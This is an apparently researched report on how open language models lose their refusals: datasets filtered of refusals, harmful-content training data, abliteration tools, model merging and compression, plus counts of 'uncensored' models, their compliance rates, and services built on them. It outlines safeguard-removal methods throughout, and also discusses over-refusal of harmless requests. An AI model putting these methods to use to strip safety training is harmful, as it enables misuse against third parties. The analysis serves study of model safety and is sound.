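When the dataset card is unclear, the remaining option is to train a model on the data and test it before and after training on both harmful and harmless requests. Data that corrects mistaken refusals well should raise compliance with the harmless requests and leave compliance with the harmful ones almost unchanged. Tests that use only harmful requests, like the one that produced the 92.73 per cent figure, cannot show whether a dataset also corrected mistaken refusals.

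## How refusal-stripping data enter general training mixtures

Developers usually train a chat model on a mixture of datasets, which may include a refusal-filtered or harmful-content dataset alongside data for coding, mathematics and conversation. Some developers add such data on purpose, while others get it as part of a larger collection or delete refusals themselves when cleaning up another model's replies.

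### Deliberate inclusion

Lin and colleagues found 1,620 modified models that their makers had trained, rather than edited, merged or compressed. Only 637 of these (39 per cent) had model cards that listed the training data. The cards named 719 datasets, almost all of them on Hugging Face. Each dataset was used to train 5.15 models on average, which works out to nearly six datasets per model.

The study classified 454 of the 637 models as trained on harmful-content datasets and 183 as trained on refusal-filtered ones. Makers who documented their data therefore chose harmful-content datasets more than twice as often as refusal-filtered ones. The 983 who listed no data may have chosen differently.

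Many model makers seem to have wanted a capable general assistant that also does not refuse requests. The study counts 279 models trained on several datasets covering different subjects. One of them was trained on 47 datasets, including some for coding, medical questions and sexual role-play.

Readers cannot tell from a list that long which dataset changed the model's refusals. Training averages the imitation loss over the whole mixture, so a refusal-filtered dataset has little effect if the other 46 still contain plenty of refusals. Harmful-content data have a more direct effect, because they add answers to the kind of request that is refused elsewhere in the mixture.

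Capybara was the most widely used dataset, appearing in the training data of 87 models. Lin and colleagues say its maker deliberately removed alignment content, and it is one of the three filtered datasets behind the Mistral-based model discussed earlier. Its popularity does not show that it makes models stop refusing, because a good general dataset would be popular for training both uncensored and ordinary models. The researchers found most of their models by searching for words such as "uncensored", so the count leaves out most ordinary models trained on Capybara.

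### Inheritance through merged datasets

Developers can also use filtered data without choosing to. Of the 161 refusal-filtered datasets in the study, 53 merged earlier datasets, and the descriptions of another 36 mentioned removing refusals from a source. The researchers could not tell how the remaining 72 (45 per cent) were made. At least 12 of the 161 used one of the eight shared filtering scripts, so any mistakes in those scripts spread with the data.

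The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, ran into the same problem of hidden origins when it built the open model Tülu 3. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that many public datasets are assembled from others, so the developers had to trace the parts by hand. They were checking licences and weren't looking for refusals. One source they rejected was ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared online without agreeing to their use in training. The developers also had to remove a ShareGPT portion from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and drop another dataset because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT.

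ShareGPT also shows how developers can lose track of a dataset's history. Nobody released the exact version that trained the early chat model Vicuna, and later projects mostly used a community reconstruction with "unfiltered" in its name. Hartford used the same word for his WizardLM data after deleting the refusals. The name does not prove that someone also deleted refusals from ShareGPT, but a developer who sees only "ShareGPT" in a list of training datasets would not know to check.

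Writing new replies to existing prompts solves part of this problem. UltraFeedback includes prompts from Evol-Instruct, the method behind WizardLM. Ai2 used 32,778 UltraFeedback prompts in preference training for a later model, Olmo 3, but had other models write new replies, so none of the old replies carried over. However, new replies cannot restore prompts that a filter like Hartford's deleted along with the refusals.

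Inheritance can also preserve refusals. When the researchers behind *Alignment Pretraining* reused Olmo 3's data, its safety collections came with them.

### Routine cleaning of synthetic data

Many developers delete refusals for reasons unrelated to censorship. If they use another model to write replies and it refuses a harmless request, the resulting example is useless or even harmful for training. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023), a paper on arranging training data like a school curriculum, describes a simple filter for phrases such as "As an AI" and presents it as a way to remove illegal or unhelpful text. The filter removed 1 to 2 per cent of the examples, far fewer than the 40 to 50 per cent removed by a separate check for relevance.

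Hartford used the same technique on the WizardLM data, but his longer phrase list deleted a far larger share.

Some projects have since replaced phrase lists with better tools. For their detoxification data, Moskovskiy and colleagues took requests from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations and had two language models write both answers and refusals. They then trained a small multilingual classifier on these responses and published it. Such a classifier can recognise unusually worded refusals that a phrase list would miss, and it works equally well for building an uncensored model.

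Filters that don't target refusals can also remove them. Developers often keep a mathematical or coding reply only if a program confirms that it is correct, and a refusal always fails that test. This probably does little harm, since models have few reasons to decline a maths problem. The risk is greater for open-ended requests, where a language model rates the quality of each reply and may reject a sensible refusal as unhelpful.

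Wholesale deletion also removes useful replies, such as one that Willison found among Hartford's deleted rows, which asked the user for a missing text. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) tests classifiers that sort refusals in training data into finer categories, and compares their accuracy and cost with those of large language models. A developer could use such labels to delete mistaken refusals and keep the others. In their training reports, developers of open models describe different choices about which refusals to keep.

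### What open training reports removed and kept

#### Hermes

Nous Research makes Hermes, a general-purpose model series built mostly on Meta's Llama. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) lists "removal of refusals and improperly formatted responses" among its data-quality filters, along with length limits and the deletion of empty turns. Nous Research applied these filters to both existing datasets and newly generated examples.

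The developers used this filter on principle as well as for routine cleaning, though a reader who saw only the list of quality filters could easily miss that. They argue that guardrails belong in the systems people build around a model, and that putting them in the model itself cuts off lines of thought. Nous Research's *Freedom at the Frontier Hermes 3* advertises the result as "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable".

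*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a new mixture of about 5 million examples that retains "a significant portion" of the Hermes 3 data. Its account of the data mentions no new filter for refusals, but the developers had language models judge many of the new replies for coherence, relevance, style and tone. Replies that failed went back for revision, and the developers discarded any that never passed. This judging could remove refusals too, though the report does not say how often it did.

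Nous Research announced Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship". To measure refusals, its developers built RefusalBench, a set of 166 prompts in 32 categories that other models typically refuse. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories where refusing raises the score: exploitation and human trafficking, suicide and self-harm, and what the developers call minor specific harm. The largest Hermes 4 scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model of the same size and family, scored 21.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.67.

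Filtering cannot explain all of this difference. With the same training data and parameters, the Hermes model scored only 43.2 without the reasoning step and still refused many of the prompts. The exceptions also show that even developers who advertise an uncensored model want it to decline some requests.

#### Tülu and Olmo

Ai2 took the opposite approach and added refusals. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in Tülu 3's instruction data, or 12 per cent, came from three collections on safety and "noncompliance". One of these, CoCoNot, covers requests that a model should decline because they are unsafe, incomplete, unsupported or impossible to settle. It also includes harmless counterparts to these requests, which the developers found helpful against over-refusal.

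The Tülu team removed replies that mentioned particular models or their developers, so that Tülu would not claim to come from OpenAI. This filter presumably also removed some refusals, since chatbots often introduce themselves before declining.

In an experiment with the 8-billion-parameter version, the developers left out the safety collections. The model's average on a group of safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its average on the other 11 tests barely changed, from 57.1 to 56.5. Including refusal data therefore did not measurably reduce the model's performance in knowledge, mathematics or coding. This weakens the case for deleting all refusals to improve quality, though it does not justify keeping mistaken ones.

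*Tulu 3* also compares the 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3 and Hermes 3, which both started from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Tülu scored 88.3 on safety and Hermes 57.9, while Meta's own chat version scored 76.5. Nous Research deleted refusals from Hermes's data and Ai2 added many to Tülu's, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The 8-billion-parameter experiment gives a hint of how much each mattered. That model scored 74.7 even without its safety collections, perhaps because the rest of the mixture still contained ordinary refusals by GPT-4. Confirming this would require a version of Tülu trained without those refusals as well.

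For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers reused Tülu's safety prompts and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write new replies. According to *Olmo 3*, these prompts make up about 4 per cent of the instruction data for the 7-billion-parameter model. The filtering steps together removed only 0.8 to 2.2 per cent of each safety collection.

The developers were much stricter with WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. They removed material that its metadata marked as unsafe, and the stage that included this step removed 48 per cent of one batch of about 75,000 conversations. Some of the removed conversations presumably contained a harmful request and a proper refusal. Olmo 3 therefore learned to refuse mostly from curated examples rather than from refusals in real conversations.

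For the non-reasoning version, the developers also generated refusals in the training data for using external software, for cases where the model should decline because it lacks the right tool or enough information. A phrase filter would delete these examples.

Leaving out safety data can have much the same effect as filtering out refusals. OpenThinker3, trained on reasoning problems in mathematics, code and science, scored 31.6 on Olmo's safety tests. The instruction-trained version of Olmo 3 scored 65.8, although about 40 per cent of its examples came from the same source. The two started from different base models, so the data may not account for the whole gap. Still, training on an unfiltered mathematics collection can produce a model that rarely refuses, because such a collection contains few refusals.

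#### SmolLM

Hugging Face used SmolTalk, a set of 1.1 million examples, for instruction training of SmolLM2, part of its SmolLM series of small models. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) breaks SmolTalk down into 13 components. Only one, Smol-Constraints, falls under safety and noncompliance. Another of the 13 components is OpenHermes 2.5, an earlier collection from the Hermes line.

The breakdown lists each component's name and subject but not its filtering history, so it does not show whether anyone deleted refusals from OpenHermes before it entered SmolTalk, or whether Hugging Face deleted any afterwards. SmolTalk may have inherited filtering from its sources, but establishing this would require inspecting the examples or each source's records.

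### Merging and compression

A model can pass on its behaviour even to developers who never touch its training data. Model merging combines the parameters of two or more models, usually with the same architecture. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each parameter:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B$$

Here *A* and *B* are the parent models, and *t*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the share of *B*. Lin and colleagues found 744 modified models made by merging. The most common method moves between the parents along an arc instead of a straight line, and it also needs no training examples.

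Makers often merge models to combine different strengths, such as by merging one that reasons well with one that will write sexual or violent text. One model in the study came from three successive rounds of merging that drew on six models, only two of which had been modified. Makers used MergeKit, a merging tool, for 538 of the modified models, and Olmo 3's developers used the same tool to merge two versions of their model during its development.

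In one case the researchers tested both parents and the merged model on the same 55 harmful prompts. One parent complied with 47 (85.45 per cent) and the other with 26 (47.27 per cent). The merged model complied with 32 (58.18 per cent), somewhat below the midpoint between its parents. A developer who merges a modified model with a more cautious one may therefore get a model whose compliance rate falls between the two, without seeing any of either parent's training data.

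GPT-4o gave the merged model's replies an average harmfulness rating of 4.65 out of 5, closer to the 4.69 of its less cautious parent than to the other parent's 3.83. If that average covers all 55 replies, it is too high for 23 of them to be clear refusals, so the phrase test probably counted some answers as refusals. If it covers only the answered prompts, the compliance rates are the better guide.

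One case does not show a general pattern. In a sample of 12 merged models, compliance averaged 65.8 per cent, compared with 62.5 per cent for their parent models, so most of the parents must already have been fairly compliant. Lin and colleagues also cite a study by Hammoud and colleagues, who found that merging a model that refuses with one that does not often produces a model without safeguards.

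Compression is a simpler and far more common channel. Most compressed copies come from quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for many home computers. Compressed copies made up just under 75 per cent (8,647) of the modified models in the study.

Compressing a modified model by rounding its parameters spreads it to more people but only slightly changes how often it refuses. A sample of 12 compressed models answered 68.1 per cent of the harmful prompts, compared with 71.9 per cent for the models they came from. The count depends more on how many formats people want than on how many times somebody trained a model on these datasets.

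### What provenance records can and cannot reveal

A provenance record shows where a dataset or model came from and what people did to it. If every dataset and model had one, a researcher could start from a filtered dataset and find every mixture, merged model and compressed copy derived from it. Lin and colleagues built a partial family tree of this kind from the cards on Hugging Face.

The links made their classifier slightly more accurate. It labelled 91.4 per cent of the hand-checked datasets correctly when the tree included both datasets and models, and 88.9 per cent when it included only datasets. For models, adding the datasets raised accuracy from 98.3 to 98.9 per cent. Those test cases were easy, however, because the researchers had chosen models and datasets with informative descriptions. Links might help more where a card doesn't mention refusals, but the study did not measure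 that.

The most obvious weakness is missing information. The researchers could identify the development method for 98 per cent of all the modified models, but the makers of 61 per cent of the trained ones listed no datasets. Readers may be able to trace a compressed copy back through the models it came from, but often can't identify any training data. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that some makers may hide or misstate what they did.

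Even an accurate list of training datasets can mislead, because a collection's name identifies the requests but doesn't show whether the model learned to refuse them. The safety prompts in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 come from the same collections, but GPT-4o wrote many of the replies for Tülu, while Olmo's reasoning version learned from replies by DeepSeek R1. With merged datasets, one name can also refer to several copies, some with refusals and some without.

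Lin and colleagues recommend that companies offering training services vet the data their customers use. This could catch harmful-content datasets, but a scan for harmful text would probably miss refusal-filtered ones. In the researchers' check of 500 replies per dataset, GPT-4o rated only two replies toxic in the one refusal-filtered dataset they sampled, compared with an average of 15 in seven ordinary datasets. That dataset also contained no refusals, but the same could be true of any collection of maths problems or recipes.

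A more useful record would state which model wrote the replies, what each filter was meant to remove, and how many refusals the data contained before and after filtering. Developers could count the refusals with the kind of classifier that Moskovskiy and colleagues trained. Where the data are public, as with Olmo 3, outsiders can count the remaining refusals, but they need the original version to count the deleted ones. Willison could compare Hartford's file with its source line by line because both were online. That comparison may no longer be possible for a mixture built from dozens of datasets, some of them since withdrawn.

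## Two counts of modified models and how often they comply

In 2025, two studies counted modified models on Hugging Face and tested some of them on harmful requests. Lin and colleagues listed 11,598 models in data up to July, and Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, listed 8,608 in data up to September. In both studies, the modified models answered most of the harmful requests, while ordinary chat models answered about a fifth. The totals are less reliable than the compliance results because they include thousands of compressed copies and, in the larger count, several very popular unmodified models.

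### How Lin and colleagues built their list

Lin and colleagues worked from model cards, because Hugging Face had over 700,000 language models by June 2024. They searched the site for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of 41 well-known models, then added models from an online directory and from web applications. They collected 17,104 models, whose cards mentioned 1,309 datasets.

The researchers then linked these models and datasets in a graph, with an arrow to each model from every model or dataset its maker used to build it. If a model's card lists a harmful-content dataset but does not mention refusals, the arrow from that dataset is still a clue that the model may have been modified to refuse less.

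To use these clues, they turned each card into a list of 4,096 numbers and trained a graph attention network, a neural network for linked data. It computes a new list for each node *v* from the lists of its neighbours:

$$h'_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u$$

Here *h* is a node's original list, *N(v)* is the set of neighbours, *W* is a learned matrix, and α sets the weight of each neighbour. A final layer turns the new list into a probability that the model lacks safeguards.

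The network learned from 1,218 models that a directory or their own tags described as uncensored, and 1,218 from companies and non-profits whose model cards described safety training. It correctly labelled almost all the examples held back from training, while a keyword search got 74.2 per cent right and a Llama model that read each card got 85.4 per cent. However, the two groups came from different kinds of publisher, so the network may have learned partly to recognise a company's style of model card. Its mistakes included flagging Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had trained for safety, because the card warned about unpredictable output.

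### Compliance before and after modification

As a further check, Lin and colleagues gave their 55 harmful prompts to 106 models. They drew 12 models made by each of four methods (training, abliteration, merging and compression) and added the models these were made from. Those classified as uncensored answered 69.29 per cent of the prompts, and the rest answered 23.12 per cent. The paper reports 22 models in the second group, but its percentages are consistent only with 28, perhaps because some models were counted more than once.

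The 69.29 per cent figure is for this sample and isn't an estimate for all 11,598 models, because compressed copies made up a quarter of the sample but three-quarters of the full list.

Comparing each model with its own starting model is more informative. Training raised average compliance from 20.61 to 77.58 per cent, or from about 11 of the 55 prompts to about 43. Abliteration raised it from 12.51 to 68.03 per cent, or from about 7 prompts to about 37. The increases are almost equal, and with only a dozen models per method and different starting models, the results do not show that either method is stronger. Merging and compression changed compliance only slightly.

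Compliance also varied by subject. Models classified as uncensored answered 89 per cent of prompts about malware and 81 per cent about political campaigning, but only 53 per cent about hate, insults and violence, and 40 per cent about adult content. The last figure is surprising because the cards of 3,446 models on the list advertised sexual or similar role-play. The researchers' method of detecting refusals may partly explain the low figure.

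### Errors in the phrase test

The compliance rates depend on the 227 stock phrases from the dataset filters, so they share the filters' mistakes. The harmfulness scores suggest that the test often took an answer for a refusal. GPT-4o scored replies from 1, for declining, to 5, for complete compliance, and the models classified as uncensored averaged 4.24. Even if every reply that passed the phrase test had scored 5, the other 30.71 per cent must have averaged at least

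$$\frac{4.24 - 0.6929 \times 5}{0.3071} \approx 2.5$$

A clear refusal scores 1, so many of these supposed refusals must have contained harmful material. The same calculation gives a minimum average of 3.9 for hate, insults and violence, so the low compliance rate in that category is probably wrong. The minimum for adult content is 3.0.

This reasoning assumes that the average covers all replies, including the supposed refusals. Another test in the paper supports this assumption. GPT-4.1-Nano, an ordinary OpenAI model, answered 7 of 192 hateful prompts and had an average score of 1.07, which is possible with 192 whole-number scores but not with seven. If the main test averaged only the answers, the ordinary models' average of 1.94 would mean that most of their counted "answers" were close to refusals, and their 23.12 per cent would be too high. In either case, the real difference between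 the two groups is probably larger than the reported 46 percentage points.

Garbled text also passes a phrase test, because it contains no refusal. A fluent answer may still be wrong, and neither the phrase test nor GPT-4o's score shows whether malware would run or instructions would work. The results measure willingness to answer, which is only part of what makes a model dangerous.

### Sokhansanj's count and test

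Sokhansanj's simpler count used a program that searched model names, tags and cards for terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay", then removed other kinds of model, such as image generators. It did not check whether each remaining model had weakened safeguards, and someone can build a role-play model without removing refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a later paper by 10a Labs, also used a keyword search, and GPT-5 rejected 30.3 per cent of the results as irrelevant. Sokhansanj's total of 8,608 may therefore include many false matches, although it also misses modified models with unremarkable names.

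He favoured large, recent models from each family when choosing the 20 modified models to test, so they were not a random sample. Fifteen of the 20 have "abliterated" in their names, and only two have the WizardLM name associated with Hartford's filtered data. The results are therefore better evidence about abliteration than about the datasets.

DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. He avoided the standard public test sets in case the makers of modified models had trained on them. GPT-5 judged the replies to 50 prompts, counting both full and partial compliance. It treated nonsense as non-compliance, whereas a phrase test would count it as an answer.

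Judging replies with GPT-5 was more reliable than matching them against a phrase list. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies himself, and for 99.7 per cent of them GPT-5 agreed with him about whether the model had complied. Llama-3.3-70B, which Lin and colleagues used as their second judge of harmfulness, agreed with him for only 68.3 per cent. But he was the only person who labelled replies by hand, so the agreement shows only that GPT-5 applied the categories as he did.

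Modified models complied with 80.0 per cent of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for five unmodified ones. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* quotes 74.1 per cent for the modified models, but that figure comes from a preprint that the journal article replaced. A two-page notice about the article, Sokhansanj (2026), followed in January and is also worth consulting for exact figures.

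The test included only five unmodified models, so a single model can shift their average considerably. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek complied with 39 per cent of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14 per cent. The test also lacked the original versions of most of the 20 modified models, so the comparison does not measure how much each one changed.

The prompts also cover different subjects, with 12 on general harms, 14 on European rules and 24 on Chinese rules. Some of the Chinese prompts would be harmful anywhere, such as a request for help hacking a government database. Another asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which most people outside China would not call unsafe. The overall compliance rate of 80.0 per cent therefore covers both criminal and political requests. In the category for plainly harmful instructions, compliance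 rose from almost zero to more than 75 per cent, so political prompts do not explain the whole result.

Compliance increased least on prompts about bias. Sokhansanj suggests that people who modify models care less about removing those refusals. This is possible, but the test had few such prompts, and the training data these people use might be better evidence of what they care about than their models' replies.

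### Base models and downloads

Lin and colleagues list base models alongside modified ones, which affects the download figures most. The most downloaded model on their list is a base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads. Four older base models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families add about 30 million. These five account for about 28 per cent of all downloads of the 11,598 models.

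The list also includes chat models that were permissive from the start. Kim and Kim found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, as its developer released it, complied with about 70 per cent of plainly harmful requests. Its 10.5 million downloads therefore don't measure demand for models with their refusals removed.

Sokhansanj's narrower search found numerous modified models with a combined 43.1 million downloads, less than a quarter of Lin and colleagues' total. One popular unmodified chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the modified models in Sokhansanj's search combined.

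Neither total measures the number of users. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person, and someone who rents a new cloud computer for each session may download the same model many times, while a web service can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. The totals also omit copies on other sites. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five other hosting platforms.

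### Growth from 2023 to 2026

Lin and colleagues counted 42 new uploads in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj saw growth slow in 2025 and thought this was because companies were releasing fewer notable models to modify. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which covers uploads until March 2026, reports between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026, so any slowdown didn't last.

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |
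|---|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | Up to September 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Method | Search, then a trained classifier | Keyword search | Keyword search, then GPT-5 |
| Models listed | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,182 |
| Copies for easier use | 8,647 compressed | At least 4,609 in a home-computer format | 8,164 compressed |

The three totals cover different periods and use different definitions, so they do not form a trend. They also count repositories, most of which are copies. The number of original modified models is a better measure of how often somebody weakened a model's refusals. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals, released at a rate of about 89 a month until October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

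The increase coincided with the release of Heretic, Weidmann's tool for automated abliteration. Heretic accounted for more than half of new originals from November 2025. Without those, there would still be roughly 155 new originals a month, well above the earlier average, so Heretic does not explain all the growth. NPR found the same shift in method. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024.

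In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues counted 1,620 models modified by training and 548 modified by abliteration, excluding compressed copies. A year later, abliteration was the more common method. It needs no example replies, so the number of modified models can now keep growing even if nobody publishes another dataset for removing refusals.

In the 10a Labs data, the share of new uploads built on Chinese models rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. It has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability and sees no sign that makers of modified models prefer Chinese models as such.

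### What people built with them

Lin and colleagues looked at web services, open-source software and criminal forums to find out how people use these models. Of 853 web applications that advertised uncensored AI, they confirmed that 52 used at least one model on the list. They did this by reading settings pages and user discussions and by monitoring network traffic. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered sexual role-play, 15 offered uncensored chat, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 offered sexual stories. Some offered more than one.

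About 70 per cent of the 52 services charged users. Muah.AI, a role-play service with over 14,000 active users, sold memberships for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. It offered two Dolphin models under its own names, which hid where they came from. Its more expensive plans also included GPT-4 and other commercial models. Across the 52 services, 71 per cent offered at least one ordinary or closed model, so finding a modified model in a service does not prove that it produced the harmful material.

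Open-source software looked much less alarming. Two reviewers read projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 229 that used a model on the list. They judged 14 of these (6 per cent) malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. Most of the others were ordinary chat programs for home computers.

10a Labs' classifier labelled 25 per cent of 1,643 GitHub applications as malicious and the rest as ambiguous. It labelled none as harmless, although 16 per cent of the total were tools for processing documents. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 6 and 25 per cent. The applications also had few followers, with about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, or an average of seven each.

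New applications built with modified models increased from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic appeared, and 10a Labs connects it to Ollama, the program that made modified models easy to install. The growth seems to have come from easier installation rather than a wider choice of models.

On three criminal forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned models from their list. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative. One of the applications, WormGPT, was advertised as running on GPT-J-6B. The researchers also found a GitHub project that imitated Adolf Hitler and answered 94 per cent of 192 hateful prompts. Its maker had trained Pythia, a small base model, on Hitler's speeches, books and letters.

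Both of those started from base models that nobody had trained to refuse, so removing every refusal-filtered dataset from Hugging Face would not have prevented either. Private use is even harder to assess because a model on a home computer leaves no record with its developer. NPR could offer only anecdotes about it.

### The datasets' own effect

Controlled studies since 2023 have found that people can undo refusal training with little data, but this finding does not show how much any of the shared datasets contributes to the models on Hugging Face. The 12 trained models that Lin and colleagues tested had different starting models and data mixtures, and the paper does not separate those trained on refusal-filtered data from those trained on harmful content. No published study appears to train one starting model on several of these datasets and compare the results.

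The closest experiment used harmless data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small chat models on each of five datasets, including school mathematics, science questions and general instructions, and tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmful replies generally increased early in training and fell later. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, the smallest was less safe, and a Qwen model was safer.

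A fair study of refusal-stripping data would need ordinary datasets like these for comparison. It would also need more than one trained model per dataset, to allow for chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes training five models in the same way on the same data to see how much their harmfulness varied.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also show that damage to a model can look like a loss of safeguards. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these letters unsafe. The models could no longer reply sensibly, but a test that checks only for refusals would have counted them as compliant.

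Counting refusals can also miss harm. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still refused many requests after training on a public instruction dataset, but it also wrote threats and sexual insults. The original model wrote neither in the same test.

A study of the shared datasets would therefore have to test general abilities and harmfulness as well as refusals. But publishing a score for each dataset would show people which one to use. Researchers could avoid that by reporting averages for refusal-filtered and harmful-content datasets without naming individual datasets.

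### Whether modified models lose ability

Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove safeguards without making a model less capable, but the evidence is thin. In the harmful-prompt test, 0.6 per cent of the modified models' replies were errors and 2.6 per cent were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced neither. These low rates rule out severe damage in most cases, but a model can write fluent text and still have become worse at mathematics or programming. Measuring such losses would require ordinary ability tests on each model before and after modification.

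Ai2's experiment with Tülu 3 gives some indirect support, since leaving out the safety data barely affected other abilities. But the experiment kept the rest of a carefully built training mixture. Further training on a poor or narrow dataset could still damage a model, as the single-letter replies show.

A modified model is limited by the capabilities of the model it came from, even if the modification doesn't reduce them. The November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap had narrowed. An unchanged refusal-filtered dataset from 2023 can therefore contribute to a much more capable model today than WizardLM-Uncensored.

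## Datasets against Chinese political censorship

Roughly half of new modified models are now based on Chinese ones. Besides declining dangerous requests, many Chinese models refuse or slant answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and the status of Taiwan. Removing these political refusals probably has wider support than removing any other kind, because most of the questions concern history, law and public figures, and answering them is legal in most countries.

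### What Chinese models refuse and why

China's rules for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before launch. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

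Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 per cent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 per cent, while the other five refused 0 to 2.8 per cent of the time. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A weak model could make such a mistake without any political training, and two of the Chinese models were about as accurate as the non-Chinese ones. But the gap in refusals narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that regulation matters, though Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove this.

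Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government between versions of each request. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about an invented place. One of the models, Kimi, planned a petition in a Canadian city but would not do so for Chinese cities. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7 against 32.6 per cent), even when the activity supported the government.

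Four American models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, refusing 22.9 per cent of the requests about China and none about the foreign democracy. Liu and colleagues also compared refusals of political requests with refusals of other harmful requests. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests, but randomly shuffling the models' national labels produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The country swap is therefore much better evidence than the comparison between national groups.

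The best-studied model is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored but three American models did not flag as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 2.7 per cent of them. It answered the other 97.3 per cent with a stock reply favourable to China, such as a statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. A filter that searches training data for apologies would miss nearly all of these replies.

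Other Chinese models censored far fewer of the same questions. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1, censored 13.4 per cent, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030. The comparison exaggerates the gap between R1 and the other models, because the researchers had kept only questions that R1 censored. They also found that QwQ's official website was much stricter than the downloaded model, so some of the censorship comes from filters around the service. Someone running the downloaded model does not have to remove those filters.

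### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. The name presumably refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to its model card, the aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's reasoning ability.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics censored in China, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages. The company used it to select 40,000 prompts from users who had given permission, according to the company's account in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. Perplexity discarded prompts containing personal information, prepared factual answers with reasoning in R1's usual style, and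 trained R1 on the prompts and answers. Unlike Hartford's filtered WizardLM data, this dataset gave the model new answers to imitate on the subjects it had avoided.

Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of its biggest challenges. It did not disclose where the answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It also appears not to have published the 40,000 pairs. The model card lists no training dataset, so outsiders cannot check what Perplexity taught the model about each topic.

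The company tested the model on more than 1,000 prompts. Human and language-model judges rated none of R1 1776's replies as censored, compared with about 85 per cent for the original R1, about 73 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini. The figure for V3 is more than five times the rate that Naseh and colleagues found, so these percentages depend heavily on the choice of prompts and the definition of censorship. R1 1776 performed about as well as R1 on four tests of language and mathematics.

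eWeek gives an example of the change. Asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese retaliation, such as export bans and cyberattacks.

#### Fewer refusals, but more mistakes

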